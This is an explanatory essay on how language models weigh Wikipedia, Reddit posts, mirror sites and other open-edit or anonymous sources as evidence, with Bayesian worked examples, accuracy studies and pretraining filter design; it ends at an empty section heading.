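# Teaching language models to weigh collaboratively edited and anonymous sources as evidence

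## Open-edit and anonymous sources, and how they reach a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are trained on huge collections of web text, and many also search the web before answering. Much of that text comes from open-edit sources, pages that many people can change (such as a Wikipedia article), or from anonymous sources, texts with no identifiable author (such as an unsigned post on a message board). The quality of these pages varies greatly, often within one site. A system that uses them must determine how much each page should count as evidence, which is a separate problem from finding the page or repeating its contents accurately.

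Google ran into this problem in May 2024, when it released AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States. When users searched for how to stop cheese sliding off pizza, the feature suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to an 11-year-old comment on Reddit, a large discussion forum, by a user called "Fucksmith". According to The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*, the user also recommended Elmer's school glue and said the glue would add "a little unique flavor". The blogger Gruber (2024) recorded another example, in which the answer to "how many rocks should i eat" was that UC Berkeley geologists recommend at least one small rock per day. That claim came from an article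 in The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

In *AI Overviews*, a post about the episode, Google attributed these answers to the pages its system found rather than to the model making things up. Hardly anyone had asked about eating rocks before, and hardly any pages discussed it seriously. The system found one of the few pages that matched the question and, in Google's words, "faithfully linked" to it. The glue advice came from a forum, and Google considers forums usually a good source of first-hand information.

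The search worked, and the wording came through more or less intact, but the model gave the text too much weight by treating a joke as advice. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, describe the model as having taken facetious posts and articles "at face value". This could be called a reading failure, since an attentive person would spot the humor from the text alone. A person who missed the humor could still have avoided the mistake by knowing that the article came from The Onion. Such facts make up a claim's provenance, which includes who wrote it, where, when, and what they copied it from.

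Weighing a source and reporting it accurately seem to be different skills. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) split overviews from March and April 2026 into 98,020 individual claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. Those pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, and a source's credibility had little to do with how faithfully the overview reported it. Better sources alone would therefore not fix misreporting, and the glue error would have occurred even with perfect reporting.

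The rock answer gave the satirists' advice as its recommendation, then added in a second sentence that "some say" eating pebbles regularly is a bad idea because they can get stuck in the large intestine. This is a small example of a knowledge conflict, a disagreement between two retrieved documents or between a document and what the model has already learned.

Google called the answers "isolated examples" in the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, and then made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on user-written content that could mislead. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reports that The Verge got the glue advice again in June, now with a citation to a Business Insider article about the original blunder. Roytburg's colleagues at Fortune tried similar searches and got no overview. A simple ranking of websites by reputation would not have caught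 this error, because a news outlet that reports a silly claim is not vouching for it. Few readers catch such errors by checking the sources, because only about 1% of users click a source link in an overview, according to Pew Research Center findings reported by The Decoder.

### What each kind of source shows a reader

Wikipedia keeps an unusually full record of how each article was made. The revision history lists every saved version, with the date of each change and the account or other identifier behind it. A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version, so a run of reverts shows editors undoing one another's work. Editors argue about wording and sources on the talk page, and they place maintenance tags in the article, such as "citation needed" after a doubtful sentence. Administrators can also restrict who may edit a page, usually after vandalism or a long dispute. A reader can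 use this record to find out how long a sentence has been in the article, though it is harder to judge how much the record proves about that sentence. McKay, Makri and Buchanan (2024), in *[citation needed]*, review earlier research which found that Wikipedia editors added citations in response to controversy and often deleted links to weak evidence. A heavily footnoted paragraph may therefore be one that editors once disputed.

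Forum threads offer different clues. Most posters use pseudonyms, which hide their identity but stay the same from post to post, so a reader can look up what else "Fucksmith" has written. Votes measure approval, which is a poor stand-in for accuracy when people approve of a post because it is funny. Replies are often more useful, since someone may point out an error. Research that McKay and colleagues cite suggests that polite, persistent disagreement in a community can keep readers from believing misinformation, while apparent consensus can incline them to believe it.

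All of these clues depend on each community's customs. McKay and colleagues compared three Reddit communities. In r/DebunkThis, a poster must state the claim and supply at least one source for it. r/ChangeMyView permits evidence without requiring it, and r/Conspiracy does not require verifiable information. A popular post means something different in each, so knowing only that a page is on reddit.com is little help in judging it.

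An unsigned post gives almost no information beyond its text, its host site and perhaps a date. Nobody can check the author's record or tell whether the same person wrote two posts. A machine may have written them. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran a detector of machine-written text on the pages that four AI search products cited. It marked 61 of 520 Reddit pages as AI-generated, compared with 15 of 1,180 English Wikipedia pages. These are probably undercounts, because the same detector missed about 31% of the articles in a trial on 105 articles from sites that journalists had exposed as AI-written.

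The last kind of source is the mirror, a site that republishes another site's text, with or without attribution. The rock answer linked to ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), a copy of the opening of The Onion's article, posted on the website of a company that makes geological software. ResFrac had posted it because the geophysicist in The Onion's photograph was one of its advisers. The page linked to the original, so a person who visits it can work out the joke, but a system that receives only the text and the address gets what looks like a geology firm passing on geologists' advice.

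Copies also turn up in ordinary news searches. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. The tools cited syndicated and copied versions even though the excerpts were chosen so that an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. A copy can hide the original and also make one source look like two, which leads a reader who counts pages to overestimate the support for a claim.

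### Two routes into an answer

Outsiders and Google gave different accounts of how the jokes got into the overviews. 404 Media connected the glue answer to the $60 million a year that Google pays Reddit for its data, and ResFrac called the affair a case study in training language models. Google said that overviews do not simply generate text from training data and that the answers were based on web pages its search system found. Sources can reach a language model through either training or search, and each route removes different information about them.

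In training, developers adjust a model's weights, the numbers inside it, until it predicts text well. Afterwards the model can't look up the training documents and has only what its weights absorbed. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights without any retrieved document, as when a chatbot with search switched off names the capital of France. Before pretraining, the first and largest round of training, developers usually reduce web pages to plain text and leave out the address, so the model processes claims without a record of where they came from. Some hints of the source survive in the style, since encyclopedia prose does not look much like forum banter. But if a training set contained The Onion's article and several copies of it, and the developers had not removed the duplicates, the model would get the same sentences repeatedly with nothing to mark them as one joke.

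Nobody outside the companies that train language models knows exactly how much of this material they use. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) repeats a 2023 estimate that Wikipedia makes up 3% to 5% of ChatGPT's training data. That figure is second-hand and old, so it is only a rough order of magnitude.

The second route is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and places them in the model's input before it answers. If a user asks who won last night's match, the system finds a match report and the model writes its answer from that. According to Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, the system usually rewrites the question as search queries, fetches candidate pages, scores them, and gives the model selected passages.

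A retrieved passage normally keeps its title and web address, which is more provenance than pretraining text has, but it loses the context around it. Wikipedia's revision history and talk pages are at separate addresses that an ordinary search wouldn't normally fetch. Text-extraction tools also tend to keep only the main body of a page, which can mean discarding votes and the structure of replies. As a result, a sentence that a vandal inserted five minutes ago looks the same to the model as one that hundreds of editors have left alone for years.

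A system that keeps a source's address may still make poor use of it. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested a question-answering service about the European Union before Iceland's referendum of August 2026. The service answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of about 670 expert-written articles and once from open web search. (They call only the archive version RAG; here the term covers both.) Five experts flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35%), almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged archive articles far less often, and only for being out of date. When the team put a list of trusted domains in the model's instructions, the share of citations going to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%.

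Retrieval also changes how sure an answer sounds. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real search queries to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without web search. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from 2.5% of the text to 1.5% with search, and they made up 1.0% of the text in AI Overviews. Some of that confidence may be justified, because a model that has retrieved a relevant page has less reason to hedge. But if the page is a joke, the reader loses a warning sign. The comparison is correlational and could not separate the effect of search from other differences between the systems.

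### How often AI search products cite Wikipedia and Reddit

Researchers estimate how much AI search relies on these sites by submitting a set of questions and counting the links in the answers. They measure either the share of answers that link to a site or the site's share of all links, and confusing the two leads to wrong conclusions. If every answer has ten links and exactly one goes to Wikipedia, Wikipedia appears in 100% of answers but receives 10% of citations.

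Among the counts below, the one by *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) covers questions about brands; the others come from studies already introduced.

| Study | Product | Questions | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini with web search | 11,000 factual queries | 49% of queries | All social media and forums together: 0.1% of citations |
| Huang and colleagues | Google AI Overviews | Same | 28% of queries | 7% of queries |
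| Huang and colleagues | Perplexity search with a Grok model | Same | 58% of queries | All social media and forums together: 0.0% of citations |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity combined | 712 on politics, health and the environment | 3.6% of citations | 1.6% of citations |
| Liu and colleagues | ChatGPT | Products, technical facts, news and opinion | 3.2% of citations | Not given |
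| Liu and colleagues | Ten products combined | Same | Not given | 3.3% of citations |
| *What Drives AI Citations?* | Gemini | Brands | Not given | About 13% of citations |

The type of question seems to strongly affect which sites a system cites. Wikipedia was the most cited site in every system that Huang and colleagues tested, using queries that mostly ask for a fact. Liu and colleagues included shopping questions and requests for opinions. In their study, Reddit ranked first on both Google's AI search and Grok, while Wikipedia led on ChatGPT with only 3.2% of the links. The language of the query seems to have less effect on Wikipedia's rank, since Wikipedia led in 11 of the 12 query languages in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026), all except Lithuanian.

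Comparisons across studies are unreliable because set-ups differ and the products keep changing. Perplexity cited sources for every question from Liu and colleagues, but in *What Drives AI Citations?* it cited nothing in 96% of its answers. Comparisons with ordinary search are also difficult. Huang and colleagues found Wikipedia on the first page of regular Google results for 81% of queries and Reddit for 42%. These figures are far above those for AI Overviews, but a results page has nine or ten links and an overview appeared for only 57.8% of the queries. Pew instead measured shares of links and put Reddit at about 5% in both overviews and regular results, according to The Decoder. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the domains overviews cite are missing from the first page of results for the same query, so overviews don't simply summarize the results below them.

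Visible links also don't show which sources reached the model through training. An answer that doesn't cite Wikipedia may still repeat what the model learned from it. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* warns that citation audits cannot establish training sources or even all the pages retrieved.

A link is also weak evidence of how much the page contributed. Huang and colleagues broke a sample of summaries into single facts and estimated how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22.1 percentage points below the average for the sources cited alongside them, while Wikipedia scored 5.4 points above it. Google's system may discount forums, as its 2024 changes were meant to ensure, or chatty threads may contain fewer statements worth extracting. Short pages of every kind also scored low, partly because of how the team computed the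 score, and the score doesn't show whether a neglected page deserved more attention.

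## How much belief such a source deserves

Probability theory supplies a standard for judging whether a page received too much or too little weight. Suppose a source would publish a particular claim with probability h if the claim were true and f if it were false. The likelihood ratio, h/f, is how many times as likely the source is to publish the claim if it is true as if it is false.

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how to use this ratio. Once the source has published the claim, the probability that the claim is true is proportional to its prior probability (the reader's estimate before seeing the page) times h. The probability that it is false is proportional to the prior probability of falsehood times f. Dividing one by the other gives:

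posterior odds = prior odds × h/f

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If a reader gives a claim a 1 in 5 chance of being true, the prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. A source with h = 0.8 and f = 0.2 has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the two gives even odds, so the reader should now be only 50% confident even though the source is fairly good, because the claim started out unlikely.

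The ratio depends on the claim as well as the source. A plumbers' forum may have a high ratio on leaking taps but a ratio near 1 on vaccines. The Onion would print a recommendation to eat rocks whether or not geologists had made one, so its ratio on that claim is about 1 and the article should not change a reader's belief. *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia* (Fallis, 2008) points out that even fairly unreliable sources are useful to someone with the right amount of faith in them, since a reader can become somewhat more confident in a claim without accepting it.

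### When a second page may be a copy

Suppose the reader finds the same claim on a second page. With probability c, that page simply copied the first one. Otherwise it reports independently, with the same h and f. If the claim is true, the probability that both pages contain it is h × [c + (1−c)h], because the second page either copied the claim or reached it separately. If the claim is false, the probability is f × [c + (1−c)f]. The ratio for the two pages together is therefore:

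h[c + (1−c)h] / f[c + (1−c)f]

With the same source values and the same prior of 1 in 5, the results are:

| Chance that the second page is a copy (c) | Joint likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 60% |
| 0.9 | about 4.26 | about 52% |
| 1 | 4 | 50% |

A second page multiplies the odds by 4 if it is independent, but by only 1.5 if there is an even chance that it is a copy, so a moderate suspicion of copying removes most of its value as evidence.

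The formula assumes that a copier repeats the claim regardless of whether it is true. Fallis calls such a page a "non-discriminating reflector", a term from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. But an editor who checks claims before republishing them repeats true claims more often than false ones, and so adds some evidence even when every word comes from the original.

### When the claim changes trust in its source

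The calculation so far treats h and f as known. Usually a reader is unsure how reliable a source is, and the content of its claims is evidence about that. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes two models that update belief in the claim and belief in the source's reliability at the same time. In the simpler one, by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable source in effect answers at random.

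If a reader thinks a source has a 60% chance of being reliable, the probability that it asserts a claim is 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 when it is false. These values match the earlier example, so if the source asserts something the reader thought 20% likely, the reader's belief in it again rises to 50%.

Trust in the source falls at the same time. A reliable source would have made this claim only if it were true, which the reader thought 20% likely, whereas a coin-flipper would have made it half the time. The odds that the source is reliable are therefore multiplied by 0.2/0.5, which lowers trust from 60% to 37.5%. An unrelated claim from that source, also with a prior of 20%, would now reach only about 35%. If the source had instead begun with a claim the reader thought 80% likely, trust would have risen to about 71%, and the unrelated claim would have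 reached about 59%.

The reduced trust in the source should affect only its later claims. Applying it to the surprising claim too counts that claim's implausibility twice and gives 35% instead of the correct 50%.

The other model, by Olsson and Angere, allows for a source that asserts false claims more readily than true ones. For such a source, h is smaller than f, so hearing a claim from it is a reason to doubt the claim. Collins and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who recommends one car over another.

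They then tested whether people reason in these ways. In one experiment, 99 people rated how convincing claims were from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made them. For example, the claim that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by an average of 1.84 points, while unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72. A separate group of 131 people rated the speakers' reliability before and after hearing the claims. Expected claims raised these ratings by 0.45 points and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.12.

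Collins and colleagues repeated both experiments on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 79 people in each. Reliable speakers again raised belief (by 2.23 points), unreliable ones lowered it (by 1.73), and expected claims improved a speaker's standing (by 0.51). Unexpected claims lowered a speaker's standing by an estimated 0.2 points, but the range of plausible values included zero. In a last experiment, 416 people read a neutral claim, most of them after reading another claim by the same speaker. They found the neutral claim 0.64 points more convincing after an expected claim than after an unexpected one, although nobody had asked them about reliability. Neither group differed clearly from people who read the neutral claim alone.

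The Olsson and Angere model better fits how people distrust unreliable speakers, but Collins and colleagues leave open which model better describes how people should reason. For an unsigned post, a likelihood ratio below 1 would require some reason to think its author was more likely to write it if it were false than if it were true. Carelessness alone only brings the ratio closer to 1.

### The risk of entrenching a mistake

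A serious objection to judging sources by whether their claims are expected is that the reader's expectations may be wrong. If the source in the example made three unrelated claims that the reader thought were each 20% likely, trust would fall from 60% to about 9%, even if all three were true. A well-informed source would then lose its influence over the people who most need correcting. Collins and colleagues raise this worry about political polarization, noting that their participants did not know the unexpected claims to be false. In computer simulations of the Olsson and Angere model, groups typically split into opposing camps. Bruckman (2021) similarly observes that people who believe in climate change and people who doubt it use similar methods, relying on media and people they trust, though this does not make both sides right.

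If the reader later confirms the surprising claim independently, trust in the source rises to 75%, higher than where it started. Checked results should therefore count for much more than impressions of plausibility. This is especially relevant to language models, because their training data has an end date. A model trained on last year's facts will rate accurate reports of this year's changes as unlikely, so if it judged sources by agreement with its training data, it would mark down the most current ones.

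Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions along with evidence for the right answer, attributed either to an authoritative source or to an anonymous online post or individual. Both models stated higher confidence when the source was authoritative, as these norms require, but their accuracy did not always improve. Both failed a more basic test. Evidence about a different question should leave confidence unchanged, but it reduced GPT-3.5's average stated confidence on the science questions from 85% to 71%, and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. These are older models, and the experiment checked only the direction of the source's effect. Judging whether its size was right would require a value for h/f.

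### How accurate Wikipedia has proved to be

Accuracy studies are the obvious place to look for such values. In the best-known one, published in Nature in 2005, reviewers compared science articles in Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, along with 162 smaller errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica. Britannica's editors disputed the method, and Nature defended it.

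Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, went back to the raw data and found that the number of errors varied more between Wikipedia articles than between Britannica articles, which the totals don't show. Wikipedia averaged 3.9 errors per article with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3.5, compared with 3.0 and 2.4 for Britannica. Wikipedia had more articles with no errors, but two of its articles were worse than Britannica's worst. The average is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of any single Wikipedia article.

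Studies of other subjects have found more gaps than errors. Fallis reports that George Bragues found no outright errors in Wikipedia's articles on seven great philosophers, though important material was missing, and that a 2007 study of medical topics had the same result. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring et al., 2014) compared articles on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks and put accuracy at 99.7% and completeness at 83.8%. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani et al., 2025) estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact in it. That method can't detect errors that the encyclopedia repeats consistently or states only once.

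All of these are snapshots, and an article can be worse on the day someone reads it. Magnus inserted 28 false statements into biographies of philosophers, and editors corrected or flagged 10 of them (36%) within 48 hours. He then removed the rest himself. Alex Halavais added 13 false claims from one account and editors deleted them all within three hours, but Magnus suspects that they caught one and then checked the account's other edits. Dan Tynan's invented fact about a technology executive lasted three months and nearly 200 edits. When someone makes a single honest mistake, there are no other errors to lead editors to it, so the slower cases may be closer to what happens with ordinary errors.

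A model can't use a site's accuracy rate as a likelihood ratio, even if the rate is known precisely, because most statements in an encyclopedia are unsurprising, which makes a high rate easier to achieve. Suppose that 99% of a site's statements are true and that a typical one had a 90% chance of being true before the site published it. The odds rose from 9 to 99, so the likelihood ratio is 11. If the site makes a claim with a prior of 1 in 100, the same ratio should raise belief in it to only 10%. A model that treated everything on the site as 99% certain would be badly overconfident about the site's most surprising claims, which are also the ones that vandals and jokers tend to add.

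### The dispute over trusting Wikipedia

Philosophers drew different conclusions from the early studies. Fallis argues that people are better off with Wikipedia than without it, because it should be compared with what they would otherwise read. That is usually the free websites that a search engine returns, and nobody checks most of those as quickly. Wikipedia also covers more subjects than a traditional encyclopedia, gets new information to readers faster and reaches more of them. Magnus does not deny any of this, but argues that even if Wikipedia is good on balance, a reader may still have no idea whether to believe a given sentence. Because no central editor controls it, Magnus considers its contents more like "claims made in New York" than like claims made in the New York Times.

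Larry Sanger, who co-founded the site and later became a critic, argues in *The Fate of Expertise after Wikipedia* (2009) that Wikipedia's articles are good largely because other editors voluntarily defer to knowledgeable people, and that aggressive contributors drive many of those people away. To the reply that it does not matter who wrote the articles if surveys show them to be accurate, Sanger answers that this is self-defeating, because only experts can carry out such a survey. He is right that measuring accuracy requires people who know the subject, but they can test an encyclopedia without running it.

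The philosopher Wray argues in *The Epistemic Cultures of Science and Wikipedia* (2009) that scientists have a self-interested reason to be accurate because their reputations are at stake, whereas Wikipedia's contributors lose nothing when a claim turns out to be false. Wray adds that instant publication encourages gossip and jokes. Joseph Reagle, whose reply appears in P2P Foundation's *Defending Wikipedia’s methodology*, objects that Wray ignores Wikipedia's rules, which require editors to write from a neutral point of view, include no original research and make every claim verifiable. Rules can substitute for personal reputation only if someone enforces them, and Magnus's test suggests that enforcement is often slow.

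The most detailed disagreement is about whether readers can judge an article for themselves. Magnus lists five ways people assess claims online and argues that Wikipedia weakens each of them. They can rely on the author's authority, but a Wikipedia article has no single author, and an expert who recommends it may have read a version that others have since changed. They can ask whether the writer sounds like a specialist, but volunteers tidy the prose without checking the facts. They can ask whether the claim is plausible, but other people have already removed the implausible ones. They can check the parts they know about and extrapolate to the rest, but earlier readers with the same knowledge have probably corrected those parts. They can compare several sources, but many websites copy from Wikipedia.

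Magnus illustrates the point about plausibility with an example in which 9 in 10 submitted claims are false, and editors delete 95% of the false ones and keep every true one. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 true and 45 false ones survive, so nearly a third of the remaining text is wrong even though all of it looks reasonable. The same numbers support Fallis, who had replied to an earlier version of this argument that deleting absurdities protects readers who would have believed them. A claim's survival has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05, or 20, which raises the chance that it is true from 10% to 69%. It would be a mistake to raise that estimate further because the claim seems plausible, since the editors have already applied that test.

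Fallis also answers some of the other points. Traditional encyclopedias rarely name the author of each entry either, so people trust the process that produced the entry, and Wikipedia's process seems fairly reliable. Research on websites found no link between spelling mistakes and inaccuracy, so editors who fix spelling do not remove a useful clue. Readers can also consult the editing history and talk pages, and can easily recognize a word-for-word copy.

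Magnus replied that a page copied from Wikipedia a year ago may no longer match the current article, and that people also reword Wikipedia's claims on their own sites. The value of c in the formula above is then high without the reader knowing it. Readers can spot a recent prank in an article's edit history, but if many editors believe an urban myth, they will refine it over the years just as they would a true account. Magnus has the stronger case on these two points, which limit what a system can learn from Wikipedia alone.

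### What anonymity takes away

Anonymity has several separate effects, though the dispute treats it as one problem. Wray stresses that it removes accountability, because an unknown author cannot lose a reputation. It also hides conflicts of interest. Fallis mentions members of Congress who changed their own Wikipedia entries, and a tool called Wikiscanner that linked unsigned edits to the organizations whose computers they came from. Full anonymity also removes the track record that a pseudonym preserves. Finally, two unsigned posts that agree may share an author, so a reader should use a higher c for the second one in the copying formula.

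A reader can still check the contents of an unsigned text. Collins and colleagues distinguish a source whose word is the evidence from one that passes on evidence from elsewhere, such as a laboratory that reports a test result to a doctor. If an anonymous poster merely asserts that a drug is dangerous, the claim's support depends entirely on the poster's credibility. If the post links to the trial data, the poster only needs to have reported the data faithfully, and the reader can confirm that by following the link.

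Anonymity can also bring out information that would otherwise stay hidden. Fallis points out that people may keep quiet about a powerful person or organization if the target can identify them. Suppose that a company's product might have a dangerous fault. An employee might report it under their own name with probability 0.02 if the fault is real and 0.002 if it is not, a ratio of 10. With anonymity, those probabilities might be 0.30 and 0.06, a ratio of 5. An anonymous report is weaker evidence than a signed one, but a real fault is 15 times as likely to be reported. These figures are invented, and a forum that attracts pranksters could easily have a ratio close to 1. Still, a model that ignored all unsigned claims would miss real faults that employees would not report under their own names.

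Goodwin, in *The Authority of Wikipedia*, proposes contributors' visible passion for the project as another basis for trust, since readers cannot assess what anonymous contributors know. Commitment is a reason to expect effort, which helps when the facts are easy to look up, but it is much weaker evidence on a technical question that an enthusiastic amateur could get wrong. Anthony and colleagues (2007), whom Fallis cites, found that edits were likely to last if they came from anonymous contributors who had made only a few or registered contributors who had made many. An edit that lasts may still be wrong, but the finding is a reason not to treat every unsigned change as suspect.

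### Written rules for judging sources

Wikipedia and AI companies have both written down how to treat weak sources. Under Wikipedia's guideline, editors should use published sources with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. The guideline generally rules out forums, social media and other sites written mostly by their users, with an exception for recognized experts writing in their own field. It also forbids citing Wikipedia itself or any site that mirrors it. This last rule makes sense however accurate Wikipedia is, because a Wikipedia article that supports another is a copy with c close to 1, and the footnote would suggest corroboration where none exists.

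These rules determine what an editor may write, and can exclude a true claim that no reliable source has published. MIT Technology Review's *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* (2008) complained that Wikipedia had redefined the word "truth" in this way. *Wikipedia and the Representation of Reality* also describes a gap between the formal rules and the often unspoken norms that editors follow in practice.

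AI developers' guidelines leave much more to judgment. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgment about search results and documents, for example by trusting a well-established programming tool but showing "appropriate skepticism" toward low-quality or unreliable websites. Claude's confidence should also match the evidence, even when that conflicts with an official body's position. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, favors views with support from reliable sources and adds that these need not be conventional ones. By default, it also gives web pages no authority to instruct a model, but this is a security rule and doesn't prevent a page from being good evidence. Neither document defines a low-quality site or gives a procedure for deciding how much weight one deserves.

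A town council's website lists a small museum as open, but nobody has updated the page for two years. A forum user writes, correctly, that the museum closed last month. If the museum had a 20% chance of closing in that time, and the council had a 50% chance of leaving the page unchanged after a closure, the unchanged page lowers the odds of closure from 1:4 to 1:8. A forum post with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises them to 1:2, or a 33% chance that the museum has closed. A second, independent post would raise that chance to 67%, but a second post with a 90% chance of being a copy would raise it only to about 35%. If the page were old enough that the chance of closure was 50% before considering the unchanged page, one post would raise the chance to 67%.

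Under Wikipedia's guideline, an editor could not cite the forum post. The editor could remove the outdated statement, since the guideline warns that sources can become inaccurate with age. But the editor would have to wait for a newspaper or the council to report the closure before adding it. The delay is reasonable for an encyclopedia, because later readers cannot check one editor's hunch about a forum user.

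A chatbot advising someone who plans to visit tomorrow has a different task. Under Anthropic's wording, Claude could give the post some weight, but a model could equally dismiss it because it came from a forum. Given only this one post, the calculation still shows that the museum is more likely to be open than closed. A good answer would mention that the official page is two years old, report the recent claim that the museum has closed, and suggest calling before the trip.

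## How pretraining shapes a model's trust in sources

For a model in training, trusting a source means that a claim from that source changes the model's later answers more than the same claim from elsewhere would. Pretraining gives the model no values of h and f for its sources. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) notes that the training rule typically ignores where or when a text appeared. Some sources may still influence the model more than others, either because developers include more of their text or because the model picks up clues that distinguish reliable text from unreliable text.

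### Developers' choices

Developers judge sources before training starts, when they decide which pages to keep and how often to repeat them. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose web pages, keeping those linked in posts with a score of at least three. OpenAI left Wikipedia out of that collection but included it in GPT-3's training data a year later. GPT-3 went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but through less than half of its much larger web crawl, so a Wikipedia sentence appeared in training nearly eight times as often, on average, as a sentence from the crawl.

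Developers now rely mainly on quality filters, small programs that score each page by its resemblance to favored text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 favored pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and the Reddit-linked collection. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes a newer filter from the DataComp-LM project. Its examples of good text are machine-written answers to instructions and the top-voted answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. It uses random web pages as bad examples, and does not use Wikipedia or books as good ones. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the web pages used to train OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, were the top 10% by this kind of score. Reddit votes therefore still affect what a model learns, but a page now benefits from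 reading like a popular Reddit answer and no longer needs a link from Reddit.

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents the institute's next model in unusual detail. The team started with 252.6 billion crawled documents and used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, non-English text and pages of unsuitable length, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced these to 9.7 billion. They then scored the remaining pages with a filter like DataComp-LM's, adding two collections of chatbot conversations to the favored examples. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, discarded the lowest-scoring 40%, and repeated the best up to seven times.

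Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of the final mix, about 2.5 billion of 5.9 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). That is roughly a hundredth of the share in the old estimate for ChatGPT. The team drew this text from a pool of 3.7 billion tokens, so they used part of the encyclopedia about once instead of repeating it as OpenAI had. More Wikipedia text may have come in through the web crawl. Still, web pages supply 76% of the mix, so the quality filter affects this model far more than any decision about Wikipedia.

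The filter measures resemblance, not accuracy, so a confident and readable falsehood can score higher than a correct but garbled forum post. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) uses a program to reword existing web pages in order to investigate whether such filters reward an encyclopedic style more than educational content. Developers have a practical reason to keep using these filters, because they reduce the computation needed for training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which adopts Olmo 3's scheme of repeating pages by quality tier, reports that its own classifier gives a 1.35-fold gain in computing efficiency over the DataComp-LM filter on general web text.

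When a developer repeats a page in training, the repetition adds no evidence (c = 1 in the copying formula), yet each pass adjusts the model's weights toward the page again. Removing duplicates first at least lets developers choose which pages to repeat. But Olmo 3's developers kept the most recently crawled page from each group of near-identical pages, so the surviving copy of an article could be from a mirror site.

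### When training texts contradict each other

Training data still contains many contradictions after filtering. The simplest expectation is that a model will give each claim probability in proportion to how often it appears. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training also favors the correct answer when it appears no more often than incorrect answers.

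Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Earlier studies usually checked whether a model gave the correct answer more probability than one particular wrong answer. That test is too easy when there are many possible mistakes, because a model that merely copies frequencies will spread half its probability across all of them. Krestnikov therefore used:

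share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)]

A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. When the wrong solutions contained random mistakes, a model with 86 million parameters (individual weights) scored 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer. When the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, the 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the right and wrong answers had equal length. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. There was still a slight preference for the correct answer (55.6%) under one consistent rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

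The frequency of errors mattered much more when the errors were consistent. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, it preferred the false answer in 90%. Krestnikov also tested consistent errors in Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan", and the models showed no preference for the original text.

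These models are very small by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial ones. But the distinction between varied and repeated mistakes matters for open-edit and anonymous sources. Careless posters make different mistakes from one another, which gives the correct answer a modest advantage. An urban myth or a widely copied joke repeats the same mistake, so a model would need a clue beyond the claim itself, such as the kind of author who usually repeats it.

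### Inferring a truthful kind of author

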